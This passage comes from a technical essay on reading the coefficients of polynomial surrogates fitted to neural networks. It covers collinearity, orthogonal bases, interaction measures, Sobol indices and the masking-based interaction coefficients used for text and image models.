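on inputs between 0 and 1. Coefficients above 3 suggest that the output varies by several units. In fact it starts at −0.069 when x is 0, falls to −0.402 near x = 0.75 and returns to −0.063 at x = 1, a range of only 0.34. The two large terms have opposite signs and nearly cancel. At x = 1, for instance, they contribute 3.18 and −3.18.

They cancel because x³ and x⁴ have almost the same shape between 0 and 1. If x is uniformly distributed on that interval, the correlation between two powers is

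corr(xᵐ, xⁿ) = √((2m + 1)(2n + 1)) / (m + n + 1)

which is 0.968 for x and x², and 0.992 for x³ and x⁴. Statisticians call such near-duplication collinearity. It means that the data say a good deal about the sum of the two terms and little about how to divide it between them.

Since x⁴ is roughly 0.933x³ − 0.033 on this interval, an analyst can take 1 off the coefficient of x⁴ and make up for it in the other terms, which gives

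2.1812x⁴ − 2.2419x³ − 0.1027

This lowers both large coefficients by about a third but changes the output by only 0.029 on average. The original formula had a mean absolute error of 0.0220, so the new one has an error of at most 0.051. That is still lower than the error of 0.0566 for −0.5060x, the formula that symbolic regression found for the same network. A reader who treated 3.1812 as a fact about the network would be relying on an arbitrary choice.

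Centring removes part of the collinearity. Lockhart's university lecture notes, *STAT 350*, fit a polynomial of degree 5 to ten observations of a cost over time, counting the years from 1975.5. For ten consecutive years around that date, the correlation between the year and its square is 0.9999998 with calendar years and zero with years counted from 1975.5. But x and x³ still rise together, and their correlation is 0.917 for inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1.

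### Orthogonal polynomials

A more thorough solution is to use building blocks that do not overlap. Two functions are orthogonal on an interval if their product averages to zero over it. The Legendre polynomials have this property for evenly distributed inputs. Each has a higher degree than the one before, and between them they can express any polynomial. Here is the one-variable polynomial from Marton and colleagues rewritten in the Legendre polynomials for the interval from 0 to 1:

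| Building block | Coefficient | Share of the output's variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.227 | none (constant) |
| 2x − 1 | −0.156 | 55.6% |
| 6x² − 6x + 1 | 0.115 | 18.1% |
| 20x³ − 30x² + 12x − 1 | 0.159 | 24.8% |
| 70x⁴ − 140x³ + 90x² − 20x + 1 | 0.045 | 1.6% |

Every building block has a maximum absolute value of 1 on the interval, so the small coefficients correctly indicate a small variation in output. The best coefficient for the block of degree n is the average of the block times the function, multiplied by 2n + 1. This calculation involves no other block, so adding or removing one does not change the other coefficients. Deleting the last row of the table still leaves 98.4% of the variance, but deleting the x⁴ term from the original formula leaves −3.1752x³ − 0.0694, which gives −3.24 at x = 1 instead of −0.06.

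The Legendre form is harder to read. The constant is still the average output, and doubling the second coefficient gives −0.31, the slope of the best straight line through the curve. But the remaining blocks are waves with no everyday meaning, and few people could sketch the curve from their coefficients. The formula has also grown from three terms to five, and even x³ alone takes four Legendre terms. The blocks also depend on the reference distribution. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, Legendre polynomials are no longer orthogonal, and Hermite polynomials are needed instead. With several variables, products of such blocks can be used to divide up the variance, which the next section does for interactions.

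### Slopes

Analysts can keep the ordinary monomials and read the slope, or partial derivative, instead of the coefficient, as in the previous section's calculation for x2. For 2 + 3x1 + x2 − 2x1x2, the slope in x1 is 3 − 2x2. The shifted formula, where z2 = x2 − 4, gives the same slope, written as −5 − 2z2. Unlike the coefficient, the slope includes every term in which the variable occurs and does not depend on the origin, but it still depends on the units.

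When the slope varies from input to input, the average derivative summarises it in a single number, the mean of the slope over the reference distribution. If x2 averages 1, the average slope in x1 is 3 − 2 = 1. For a polynomial of degree 2, the average slope equals the slope at the average input, which is the coefficient of x1 after centring. This is a good reason to centre such polynomials. At higher degrees, the two slopes can differ.

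A variable's average slope can be close to zero even when the variable matters. In the one-variable example, the slope ranges from −0.79 to 3.20, but its average between 0 and 1 is only 0.006 because the function has almost the same value at both ends. The average absolute slope is 0.67, which shows that x matters.

Interactions can hide an effect in the same way. *nn2poly* compares its polynomials with NeuralSens, a package that computes partial derivatives directly from the network, without a surrogate. For the network that had learned 2 − 2x1 + 5x2x3 + 3x4, the slopes in x1 and x4 were concentrated around clear values, while those in x2 and x3 were widely spread and had no clear sign. The spread correctly indicates that the effect of x2 varies, although the comparison presents it as a weakness of derivatives. The true slope in x2 is 5x3, which is positive for about half of the inputs and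 negative for the other half, so it has no overall sign. The polynomial is more useful for showing that the effect varies with x3, which the spread does not show.

### Misreadings in published research

People trained in statistics also misread these coefficients. *Understanding Interaction Models* (Brambor, Clark and Golder, 2006) surveyed articles published between 1998 and 2002 in three leading political science journals. Only 10% of the articles that used interaction models followed all four of the paper's recommendations. One recommendation is to include the single variables along with their product, which is the marginality principle. Another is not to interpret the coefficient of a single variable as its effect regardless of the other variable.

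The 10% is the share of articles that followed all four recommendations, so the other 90% did not necessarily misread a coefficient. Some may only have omitted a term or not reported how the effect varied. Practice has since improved, and such misreadings were rare in five leading journals between 2006 and 2015, largely because researchers plotted the slope against the other variable. This is easy with one interaction, but in the fifteen-term polynomial the slope in x2 depends on six other variables, so no single plot can show it.

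### How to read a coefficient safely

The five-term polynomial from the first section serves as an example:

−0.0749x0x1x4 + 0.5084x1x2 − 0.2185x1x4 − 0.432x2x4² + 0.0939x3²x4

Suppose that the question is how x1 affects the output.

1. Establish the units, the zero and the distribution of every input. Here all five inputs are evenly distributed between 0 and 1.
2. Collect all the terms that contain the variable. If the only one is the variable itself to the first power, its coefficient is the effect per unit, and steps 3 and 4 are unnecessary. Here there are three.
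3. Take the derivative. The slope in x1 is −0.0749x0x4 + 0.5084x2 − 0.2185x4.
4. Find the average and the range of the slope over the reference distribution. The average is 0.126 and the range is −0.293 to 0.508. The slope is negative for about a quarter of the inputs, so "x1 raises the output" is true on average but not always.
5. Multiply the average slope by a typical change in the variable. The standard deviation of x1 is 0.289, which gives a change in output of about 0.036. The formula's mean absolute error is 0.0068, so the effect is about five times the size of the error.
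6. Change x1 by the same amount in the network itself, at several different inputs, and compare the results with the formula's. Two functions can have nearly equal outputs and quite different slopes.

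## What an interaction coefficient means

In the last example, the slope in x1 depended on x0, x2 and x4. Two inputs interact when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other, and polynomials represent this with product terms. Premise 3 is that each coefficient gives the influence of its combination of variables, so it covers these terms too.

### Two definitions of interaction

*Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) defines an interaction between x1 and x2 by the mixed partial derivative ∂²f/∂x1∂x2, the rate at which the slope in x1 changes as x2 rises. If this derivative is zero everywhere, x1 and x2 do not interact. For f = 4x1 − 3x2x3, the mixed derivative is −3 for x2 and x3, and zero for x1 and x2.

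The other definition uses additivity. Two inputs, x1 and x2, do not interact if f is the sum of two functions, one that does not depend on x1 and one that does not depend on x2.

For smooth functions the definitions agree. Hold any other inputs fixed. If f = a(x1) + b(x2), differentiating by x1 removes b, and differentiating the result by x2 leaves zero. For the reverse, suppose that the mixed derivative is zero everywhere. The slope in x1 then has the same value s(x1) whatever x2 is, and adding up the slope from x1 = 0 gives

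f(x1, x2) = f(0, x2) + ∫₀^x1 s(t) dt

The first part depends only on x2 and the second only on x1, so f is additive.

The condition of smoothness matters because ReLU networks have kinks. The function max(0, x1 + x2) has a mixed derivative of zero everywhere except on the line x1 + x2 = 0, where the derivative does not exist. Yet its inputs interact. Raising x1 from −1 to 1 adds nothing to the output when x2 is −1, and adds 2 when x2 is 1. For such functions one can use a difference instead:

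f(a′, b′) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a, b)

We can measure how x1 and x2 interact by taking the effect of moving x1 from a to a′ when x2 = b′ and subtracting the effect of the same move when x2 = b. This difference takes only four evaluations of the network to compute, and it is zero for every choice of values exactly when x1 and x2 do not interact. For a single term c·x1x2, it equals c times the change in x1 times the change in x2.

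### Product terms, interactions and correlations

A product term is part of a formula, an interaction is a property of a function, and a correlation is a property of the data. Once like terms are combined, a polynomial that contains x1x2 always has some interaction between x1 and x2, because the other terms can't cancel x1x2 everywhere, though they can nearly cancel it. In x1x2 − x1x2², with both inputs between 0 and 1, the mixed derivative is 1 − 2x2, which averages zero, and the variance due to the interaction is only a fifteenth of what x1x2 would produce alone. Friedman and Popescu give the same warning about their models, which are sums of if-then rules. A rule that contains several variables doesn't guarantee a substantial interaction between them, so one has to analyse the whole function.

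Correlation is a separate matter. The function x1 + x2 has no interaction however strongly its inputs are correlated, and x1x2 has one even if they are independent. But correlation makes interactions harder to identify. If x2 is nearly equal to x1, then x1x2 is nearly equal to x1², and a fitting procedure may choose either. Friedman and Popescu call an interaction that enters a model in this way spurious. (A later section returns to correlated inputs.)

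### One variable in four terms

Here again is the five-term polynomial from Marton and colleagues:

−0.0749x0x1x4 + 0.5084x1x2 − 0.2185x1x4 − 0.432x2x4² + 0.0939x3²x4

The variable x4 occurs in four of the five terms. The slope in x4 is

−0.0749x0x1 − 0.2185x1 − 0.864x2x4 + 0.0939x3²

which depends on all five inputs, including x4 itself. For inputs between 0 and 1, it ranges from −1.157 to 0.094 and averages −0.313. None of the four coefficients comes close to describing this.

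The coefficients do not always describe the interactions either. Differentiating again gives the mixed derivative for each pair that includes x4:

| Pair | Mixed derivative | Range |
|---|---|---|
| x0 and x4 | −0.0749x1 | −0.075 to 0 |
| x1 and x4 | −0.2185 − 0.0749x0 | −0.293 to −0.219 |
| x2 and x4 | −0.864x4 | −0.864 to 0 |
| x3 and x4 | 0.1878x3 | 0 to 0.188 |

The coefficient of x1x4, −0.2185, is the strength of that interaction only where x0 is zero. The product x1x2 is the only one whose coefficient is the interaction's strength at all inputs, because it contains no powers and is not a factor of any other term. Each unit increase in x2 adds 0.5084 to the slope in x1.

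### Dividing the variance

Mixed derivatives show where inputs interact, but not how much of the output's variation is due to the interaction. A formula's terms don't show this either, because the same function can be written in several ways. For example,

x1x2 = (x1 − ½)(x2 − ½) + ½x1 + ½x2 − ¼

The left side is a single product, while the right side has a product and two single-variable terms. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, point out that models that seem to contradict each other can therefore represent the same function. They define a pure interaction as the variance that no smaller set of the variables can represent. When they converted additive models with interactions to this form, the effects changed greatly, and some contradicted the original ones.

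Their definition matches the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), a decomposition that goes back to Hoeffding and Sobol. For independent inputs, it works as follows:

1. Average the output over all inputs. This gives a constant, f0.
2. For each variable, average the output over all the other variables and subtract f0. This gives the main effect, such as f1(x1).
3. For each pair, average over all the other variables, then subtract f0 and the two main effects. This gives the two-way interaction, such as f12(x1, x2).
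4. Continue with triples and larger sets, each time subtracting everything already found for smaller sets.

The components add up to f. Each one averages to zero over any of its own variables, which makes every pair of components uncorrelated. For example, the product of f1 and f12 averages to zero over x2, because f1 does not depend on x2 and f12 averages to zero over it. The variances of the components therefore add up to the variance of the output, and each component's share of the output variance is its Sobol index.

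Take f = x1x2, with both inputs evenly distributed between 0 and 1. The average output is ¼. Averaging over x2 gives ½x1, so the main effect of x1 is ½x1 − ¼, or ½(x1 − ½). The main effect of x2 has the same form. Subtracting the average and both main effects from x1x2 leaves (x1 − ½)(x2 − ½).

Each input has variance 1/12, so each main effect has variance ¼ × 1/12 = 3/144, and the interaction has variance 1/12 × 1/12 = 1/144. The total is 7/144. Each main effect therefore accounts for 3/7 of the variance and the interaction for only 1/7, even though the formula is just a product.

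If the inputs run from −1 to 1 instead, averaging x1x2 over either variable gives zero. The main effects vanish, and the interaction accounts for all of the variance. In general, if both inputs have mean m and standard deviation s, the interaction's share is

1 / (1 + 2m²/s²)

For inputs between 10 and 11, this is less than 0.04%. The coefficient and the mixed derivative are 1 in all three cases. Whether two inputs interact depends on the function, but how much the interaction matters also depends on the reference distribution.

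Applying the same steps to the five-term polynomial, with independent inputs between 0 and 1, gives these shares:

| Component | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| x4 alone | 57.2% |
| x1 alone | 9.0% |
| x2 alone | 6.9% |
| x3 alone | 1.3% |
| x0 alone | 0.2% |
| x1 with x2 | 12.2% |
| x2 with x4 | 9.4% |
| x1 with x4 | 3.1% |
| x3 with x4 | 0.4% |
| All other interactions | 0.2% |

The polynomial has no single-variable terms, but main effects account for about three quarters of its variance. The largest component is the main effect of x4. The term with the largest coefficient, x1x2, produces an interaction that accounts for 12.2% of the variance. Together, the components that involve x0 have a standard deviation of about 0.007. This is roughly the same as the polynomial's mean absolute error of 0.0068, so these components are weak evidence that the network uses x0.

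Other measures of interaction strength use different denominators. Friedman and Popescu's H² statistic for a pair of inputs averages out the other inputs, then divides the variance due to the interaction by the variance that remains. For x1 and x2 in this polynomial, H² is 43%, while the Sobol index is 12.2%. H² measures how far the joint effect of x1 and x2 departs from a sum of separate effects, and the Sobol index measures how much that departure contributes to the output's variance. Friedman and Popescu note that an interaction can be clearly present but have little influence on the output, and suggest changing the denominator to measure influence.

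### Sobol indices from squared coefficients

The Legendre polynomials from the previous section make the calculation easier. Scale each one to have a variance of 1, and use products of them for several variables. For inputs between 0 and 1, the first is φ(x) = √3(2x − 1), and

x1x2 = 0.25 + 0.144φ(x1) + 0.144φ(x2) + 0.083φ(x1)φ(x2)

The building blocks are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so the variance of the output is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant. The squares are 1/48, 1/48 and 1/144, which are the variances found above. The Sobol index of a pair is the sum of the squared coefficients of all blocks that contain exactly those two variables, divided by the total variance.

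Engineers call such a formula a polynomial chaos expansion. *Global sensitivity analysis using polynomial chaos expansions* (Sudret, 2008) used it as a surrogate for physical and mathematical models and computed the Sobol indices directly from the coefficients. *Sparse polynomial chaos expansions and adaptive stochastic finite elements* (Blatman and Sudret, 2008) added an algorithm that automatically detects the significant coefficients, which keeps the expansion short.

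In this basis a version of premise 3 is true, because each squared coefficient is the variance due to its block. The indices still describe the surrogate, so their accuracy for the network depends on how well the surrogate fits it. *Polynomial chaos expansion for sensitivity analysis* reports that the indices converge quickly when the output is smooth, but that the method requires too much computation beyond about 10 to 20 inputs and works poorly on non-smooth outputs. A ReLU network may be a poor candidate because of both its number of inputs and its non-smooth output.

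### The scale of the output

Whether inputs interact also depends on how the output is expressed. The area of a rectangle is x1x2, so length and width interact. The logarithm of the area is log x1 + log x2, which is additive. For any smooth transformation h of the output,

∂²h(f)/∂x1∂x2 = h′(f) × ∂²f/∂x1∂x2 + h″(f) × ∂f/∂x1 × ∂f/∂x2

The second part creates an interaction whenever h is curved and both inputs have an effect. It can also cancel an existing interaction, as it does for the logarithm of an area.

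This matters for classifiers. A network that chooses between two classes usually computes a score and converts it into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−score). Suppose that the score is −4 + 2x1 + 2x2, which has no interaction. Raising x1 from 0 to 1 then has these effects on the probability:

| Value of x2 | Probability before | Probability after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.101 |
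| 1 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.381 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.381 |
| 3 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.101 |

On the probability scale, x2 first strengthens the effect of x1 and later weakens it. Both changes come entirely from the sigmoid, which flattens near 0 and 1, not from how the network combines the two inputs.

Interactions have been defined on both the score and the probability. *A lasso for hierarchical interactions* (Bien, Taylor and Tibshirani, 2012) puts the product terms inside the sigmoid, so its interactions are defined on the score. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) also decomposes the score. Friedman and Popescu's reference model for a classifier without interactions is additive in the probability, which is clipped to between 0 and 1.

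The score is usually the better scale for a short polynomial. A polynomial fitted to probabilities needs product terms for every pair of influential inputs just to imitate the sigmoid, and it can still return values outside the range from 0 to 1. However, large differences in score may barely change the probability. Scores of 8 and 10 both give a probability above 0.999, yet a least-squares fit penalizes an error of 2 there as much as an error of 2 near zero, where it could change the decision. It therefore makes sense to fit the polynomial to the score, then convert its outputs into probabilities and check the fidelity again.

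### Three-way terms

Three inputs have a three-way interaction if the strength of the interaction between two of them depends on the third. For a smooth function f and inputs x0, x1 and x4, this means that ∂³f/∂x0∂x1∂x4 is nonzero somewhere. Without such an interaction, f is a sum of three functions, each of which leaves out a different one of the three inputs. The term x2x4² has degree 3 but is only a two-way interaction, because it contains only two distinct variables.

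In the five-term polynomial, the term −0.0749x0x1x4 makes the interaction between x1 and x4 vary from −0.219 to −0.293 as x0 goes from 0 to 1. The three-way component accounts for only 0.02% of the variance, partly because the coefficient is small and partly because all the inputs are positive. With inputs between 0 and 1, the variance of x1x2x3 alone is 73% main effects, 24% two-way interactions and 3% three-way interaction, whereas with inputs between −1 and 1 it is entirely three-way interaction.

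Refaeli and colleagues provide some evidence on whether higher orders improve predictions. They used a bicycle rental dataset to train networks built as sums of components, each of which receives only a few inputs. Accuracy rose very little, from 0.9163 to 0.9180, when the maximum number of inputs per component went from two to three, and somewhat more, to 0.9295, when it went to four. The researchers also allowed larger groups of connected inputs at each step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order.

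Their main result is about how the order of interactions affects the difficulty of finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a prediction. A set guarantees a prediction if the predicted class stays the same however the remaining inputs vary within a given range. If each component has one input, the number of queries to a verification program grows only linearly. With interactions, even of a fixed low order, the problem is as hard in the worst case as it is for an unrestricted network. It becomes manageable if the interactions divide the inputs into small, non-overlapping groups.

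The proof is about components that are neural networks, so it does not apply directly to monomials. But it is another sign that overlapping terms, like those in the fifteen-term polynomial, can cause difficulty even when every term is short.

### The heredity rule

Many statisticians keep a product in a model only if they also keep its parts. Under strong heredity, x1x2 may appear only if both x1 and x2 have terms of their own. Under weak heredity, one of them is enough. *Topological Techniques in Model Selection* (2019) notes that both rules, as usually stated, concern only pairwise products. Strong heredity is the marginality principle from the previous section, restricted to these products. For x0x1x4, marginality would also require x0, x1, x4, x0x1, x0x4 and x1x4.

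Bien and colleagues give two arguments for heredity besides the problem of the origin, covered in the previous section. The first, due to Cox, is that large main effects are more likely to come with appreciable interactions, so it is efficient to look for interactions among variables with large main effects. The second is that heredity can reduce the number of variables a person has to measure. Fifteen coefficients can cover five variables and all ten of their pairwise products, whereas fifteen products with no variable in common involve thirty variables. In a test on 572 olive oil samples with eight measured fatty acids, models with five coefficients used an average of four acids under strong heredity and six without it.

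These arguments are weaker for surrogates. A surrogate that uses fewer inputs doesn't reduce the number of measurements, because the network still needs all of its inputs, but it does give the reader fewer variables to follow. Cox's argument is about finding interactions in limited, noisy data, while an analyst can query a network as often as necessary. Heredity still shortens the long search through possible products.

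One argument against heredity is that it makes formulas longer. Another is that some functions violate it. For example, for inputs between −1 and 1, a procedure that first selects single variables would miss x1x2, just as it missed the parabola in the previous section.

A milder alternative is to prefer a main effect over an interaction only when they explain the output equally well. In *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling*, Echarghaoui and Tibshirani (2025) instead fit a small regression with x1, x2 and x1x2 for every pair of inputs, and judge the product by what it adds to the other two. The final model may contain the product without x1 or x2 as separate terms. On HIV drug-resistance data with 69 mutations as inputs, two versions of the method each selected 24 main effects and the same four interactions.

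They also compared the method with Glinternet, which enforces strong heredity, on simulated data that included functions with and without heredity. Their models typically had about a tenth as many terms as Glinternet's, with an average R² on new data of 0.30 to 0.33, compared with 0.35 for Glinternet. Glinternet found more of the true interactions but also included many false ones. Enforcing heredity therefore does not guarantee a short formula, though it may not be the cause of these differences, since the methods also differ in other ways.

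Echarghaoui and Tibshirani point out that heredity often appears without being enforced. Their method standardises the variables before fitting, and converting the result back to the original units adds single-variable terms, for the reasons given in the previous section. The reverse happens with the five-term polynomial, which breaks even weak heredity as printed but has a single-variable term for each of its five variables once every input is measured from 0.5. Whether a formula satisfies heredity therefore depends partly on notation, and a better question is whether the function has main effects over the reference distribution.

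### Checking the shape of an interaction

A product term assumes a particular shape of interaction, and the network may have learned a different one. The *SAILS* method can test this. To study x1, it divides the input's range into intervals. For each data point in an interval, it moves x1 from one end of the interval to the other, holds the other inputs fixed, and records the slope of the output. If x1 had no interactions, all points in a narrow interval would have nearly the same slope. *SAILS* then fits a generalised additive model to the slopes, with one curve for each of the other inputs. If the curve for x2 is not flat, this indicates an interaction between x1 and x2.

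The curves also show the shape of the interaction. If the curve for x2 is the same in every interval, the interaction is linear in x1, as in x1x2 or x1x2². If the curves differ only by a scaling factor, the interaction is a function of x1 times a function of x2, as in x1²x2. Every monomial in two variables has one of these shapes, so no single monomial can represent an interaction that has neither, such as sin(πx1x2). A sum of several monomials might come close.

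In simulations with nine inputs and only pairwise interactions, the method distinguished these shapes perfectly when the inputs were independent. It also classified an irrelevant input as non-interacting even though its correlation with x1 was about 0.85. In a model of electricity consumption in Tetouan, Morocco, none of the six interactions tested between solar radiation and other inputs reached the threshold for either simple shape, although the one with wind speed came close. That model was a collection of decision trees, whose outputs change in steps, so the result does not show that interactions learned by neural networks would fit the simple shapes as poorly.

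The additive model for the slopes leaves out three-way interactions, because these would make the slope in x1 depend on a combination of other inputs. *SAILS* therefore suggests checking the model's R², since a low value could reveal higher-order interactions. The check did not work in the paper's simulations, where the average R² was 1.000 to three decimal places both for functions with only pairwise interactions and for functions that contained x1x2x3, cos(πx1x2x4) and x1²x5x6².

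The sample size probably explains this. The 1,000 data points fell into 19 intervals, about 53 per interval, and each additive model had roughly 50 coefficients. A model with almost as many coefficients as data points can fit nearly anything. The developers acknowledge that R² on the fitted points cannot detect overfitting. R² on points left out of the fit would be more informative. In the Tetouan application, which had much more data, the average R² was 0.96, and the unexplained 4% of the variance could come from higher-order interactions or from the steps in the model's output.

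An analyst can test the network directly for a three-way interaction by extending the four-point difference to eight points. The analyst picks a low and a high value for each of the three inputs, evaluates the network at all eight combinations, adds the outputs where an odd number of the inputs are high, and subtracts the others. A result other than zero shows a three-way interaction. In the five-term polynomial, the result for x0, x1 and x4 is −0.0749 when each goes from 0 to 1. If the formula were wrong by its mean absolute error of 0.0068 at all eight points, the errors could add up to 0.054, so the network's three-way interaction might be much weaker than the coefficient suggests.

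## Polynomials over the presence and absence of inputs

The inputs so far have been numbers that can rise or fall. A word in a sentence has no such scale, but we can still build a polynomial from whether each word is present or absent. We can do the same with patches of an image.

### From words to variables

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Each of the six words has a variable that equals 1 if the word is in the text and 0 if the analyst has masked it, that is, replaced it with something that stands for its absence. To explain a classifier of film reviews, Kang and colleagues replace masked words with the model's placeholder for unknown words, run the network and record its score for the positive class. For pictures, they divide the image into a 6-by-8 grid and blur the masked cells. If the network writes text instead of computing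 a score, they record the log-probability it assigns to its original answer.

A six-word sentence has 2⁶ = 64 masked versions, counting the full sentence and the empty one. The network's output is a function on subsets of the words, with one number for each set of remaining words. A polynomial for this function covers only that sentence and its masked versions, so it is a local surrogate, and each new sentence needs its own polynomial.

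### The polynomial and its coefficients

Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, squaring an on-off variable doesn't change it, so higher powers can be dropped from the formula. The result is a multilinear polynomial, whose degree equals its interaction order. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible terms, one for each subset of the inputs, and the same number of masked versions.

Suppose that a classifier gives these outputs for the phrase "not good":

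| Words present | Output |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "not" | −0.2 |
| "good" | 0.8 |
| both | −0.7 |

Let x1 stand for "not" and x2 for "good". With both words masked, every term except the constant is zero, so the constant is 0. With only "not" present, the polynomial is the constant plus the coefficient of x1, which must be −0.2. In the same way, the coefficient of x2 is 0.8. The coefficient of x1x2 has to make up the rest, which is −0.7 − (−0.2) − 0.8 = −1.3. The polynomial is

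−0.2x1 + 0.8x2 − 1.3x1x2

Each step had only one possible answer, so no other multilinear polynomial gives these outputs. The same procedure works for any number of inputs. If v(T) is the output when only the words in T are present, the coefficient for a set S is

c(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

where |S| is the number of words in S. For two words this is the four-point difference from the previous section, and for three it is the eight-point one. Mathematicians call these numbers Möbius coefficients, and game theorists call them Harsanyi dividends.

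*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li et al., 2021) presents the polynomial's exact match with the network on all 2ⁿ masked inputs as a guarantee of faithfulness. The match is guaranteed because a polynomial of this kind can fit any table of 2ⁿ numbers, even random ones. Whether it explains anything therefore depends on how many of its coefficients are close to zero.

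### Three readings of "not good"

One can also code a present word as +1 and an absent one as −1. Substituting x = (1 + z)/2 for each variable gives

−0.025 − 0.425z1 + 0.075z2 − 0.325z1z2

These are Fourier coefficients. Each is the average, over all masked versions, of the output times the product of the z variables in the term. (Kang and colleagues code a present word as −1, which reverses the sign of every coefficient with an odd number of words.)

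The Shapley values are a third set of numbers, with a single score for each word. Ren and colleagues describe them as splitting each Möbius coefficient equally among its words. "Not" gets −0.2 − 0.65 = −0.85, and "good" gets 0.8 − 0.65 = 0.15.

| | "not" | "good" | Both together | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius | −0.2 | 0.8 | −1.3 | What do these words add to an otherwise masked text, beyond what smaller sets of them add? |
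| Fourier | −0.425 | 0.075 | −0.325 | For one word: what is half its average effect, over all ways of masking the rest? |
| Shapley | −0.85 | 0.15 | none | What is each word's share of the total change from 0 to −0.7? |

All three give "good" a positive number. Yet deleting "good" from the full phrase raises the output from −0.7 to −0.2, so the word lowers the output by 0.5 there. The coefficient of 0.8 applies only when the other variable is zero, meaning that the other word is masked.

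If every masked version is equally likely, the squared Fourier coefficients divide up the variance, as the squared Legendre coefficients did earlier. "Not" accounts for 62% of the variance, "good" for 2% and their interaction for 36%.

### Sparsity depends on the coding

The logical AND of n inputs equals 1 when all of them are present and 0 otherwise. In 0/1 coding, it is the single term x₁x₂…xₙ. In −1/+1 coding, it is the product of the n factors (1 + zᵢ)/2, which expands into 2ⁿ terms, each with coefficient 1/2ⁿ.

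Parity does the opposite. It equals 1 if the number of absent inputs is even and −1 if it is odd, which makes it the single term z1z2…zn. In 0/1 coding it is the product of the brackets (2xi − 1), and every subset has a non-zero coefficient. (Writing parity with the values 0 and 1 instead affects only the constant and the scale.)

| Function of 10 inputs | Terms in 0/1 coding | Terms in −1/+1 coding |
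|---|---|---|
| All present (AND) | 1 | 1,024 |
| At least one present (OR) | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| Parity | 1,024 | 1 |

Dropping small terms does not help when the inputs are coded the wrong way. The 1,023 non-constant Fourier terms of a ten-input AND each explain the same share of the variance, so any hundred of them reach an R² of only about 0.1.

The polynomial for OR is short if 1 means absent instead of present, because OR then equals 1 minus a single product. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) uses this relation to treat an OR term as an AND term with the masked and unmasked states swapped. A formula that allows both kinds of term has about twice as many candidate terms as there are masked versions of the input, so its coefficients are not unique. The analyst has to choose among many exact formulas, usually by looking for a sparse one.

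The choice of coding matters much less for low-order functions. Recoding a term with d inputs produces at most 2ᵈ terms, none of a higher order, so a three-word term becomes at most eight terms. If a network's polynomial is short and low-order in one coding, it will also be fairly short in the other.

### Evidence from trained networks

Ren and colleagues computed the Möbius coefficients of networks trained on text, images and tables. Most coefficients were close to zero, and for most networks 10 to 100 terms were enough to approximate the output. To check that the large coefficients correspond to something the network has learned, they trained two networks to imitate functions with known terms. They compared each function's true terms with the same number of its network's largest terms. The overlap, measured as the number of terms in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.97 for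 one network and 0.98 for the other.

In the largest survey, *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) examined image classifiers, a classifier of three-dimensional shapes and language models with up to 14 billion parameters. They chose ten words or image patches per input (nine regions for the shapes) and allowed both AND and OR terms. Of the 2,048 possible terms, an average of 10 to 79 were large, depending on the network. The hundred largest terms reproduced the outputs on all masked versions of the input with an R² of 0.997. The number of large terms hardly varied with network size.

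Why should this happen? *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) set out to prove that it must, under conditions that *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) lists:

1. The network has no interactions above some maximum order.
2. The output, averaged over all versions with k inputs present, never falls as k rises.
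3. The average does not collapse when inputs are masked. With k′ inputs present, it is at least (k′/k)ᵖ times the average with k present, for some fixed p.

The first condition assumes much of the conclusion. Zhang and colleagues drop it and require only the second condition and an average that changes smoothly with k. They also bound the total number of AND and OR terms. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) had noted that nobody had yet proved sparsity for the two combined.

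Averages can limit the number of terms. With AND terms only, a term of order j is active in a fraction C(k, j)/C(n, j) of the versions with k inputs present, so the averages for k = 0, 1, 2, ... determine the sum of the coefficients at each order. If that sum is small and the coefficients have the same sign, only a few can be large. But large positive and negative coefficients can also add up to a small sum, so the argument needs a limit on how much they cancel. Zhang and colleagues measured the cancellation instead of deriving it, so their result is partly proved and partly observed. Their measure runs from 0 to 1, with low values meaning heavy cancellation, and it exceeded 0.1 for about 97% of the inputs to language models and 87% of those to image classifiers.

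The conditions don't hold for every input either. In the "not good" example, the average output is 0 with no words, 0.3 with one and −0.7 with two, so it rises and then falls. Parity violates the conditions at every step. The conditions are sufficient for sparsity but not necessary, since AND has only one term yet violates smoothness. Its average output stays at 0 until all inputs are present.

There are two further reasons for caution. The first is that ten words are a small part of most prompts, and the rest stays fixed. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) argues that a few influential inputs are often enough to estimate how interactions are distributed. That may be so, but an explanation of a particular answer should also cover the other words. The second reason is premise 1, because a hundred terms, though few compared with 2,048, are many more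 than the eight coefficients that overwhelmed the readers in the apartment experiments.

A reader could cope with more terms if the same ones recurred. Zhang and colleagues found that a list of 100 terms covered 83% of the large terms in photographs of people wearing glasses and 69% in models of motorbikes.

### Finding the terms without every mask

Ten words need 1,024 runs of the network, and a hundred would need about 10³⁰. One solution is to fix a maximum order and fit the best polynomial of that order to a sample of masked inputs. *Faith-Shap* (2022) does this, requiring an exact fit for the full text and the fully masked one and giving versions close to either extreme more weight than those in the middle. With ten inputs, a version with one word present has 70 times the weight of a version with five. This is the only weighting for which the coefficients satisfy four rules carried over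 from Shapley values, one of which is that they add up to the total change in output.

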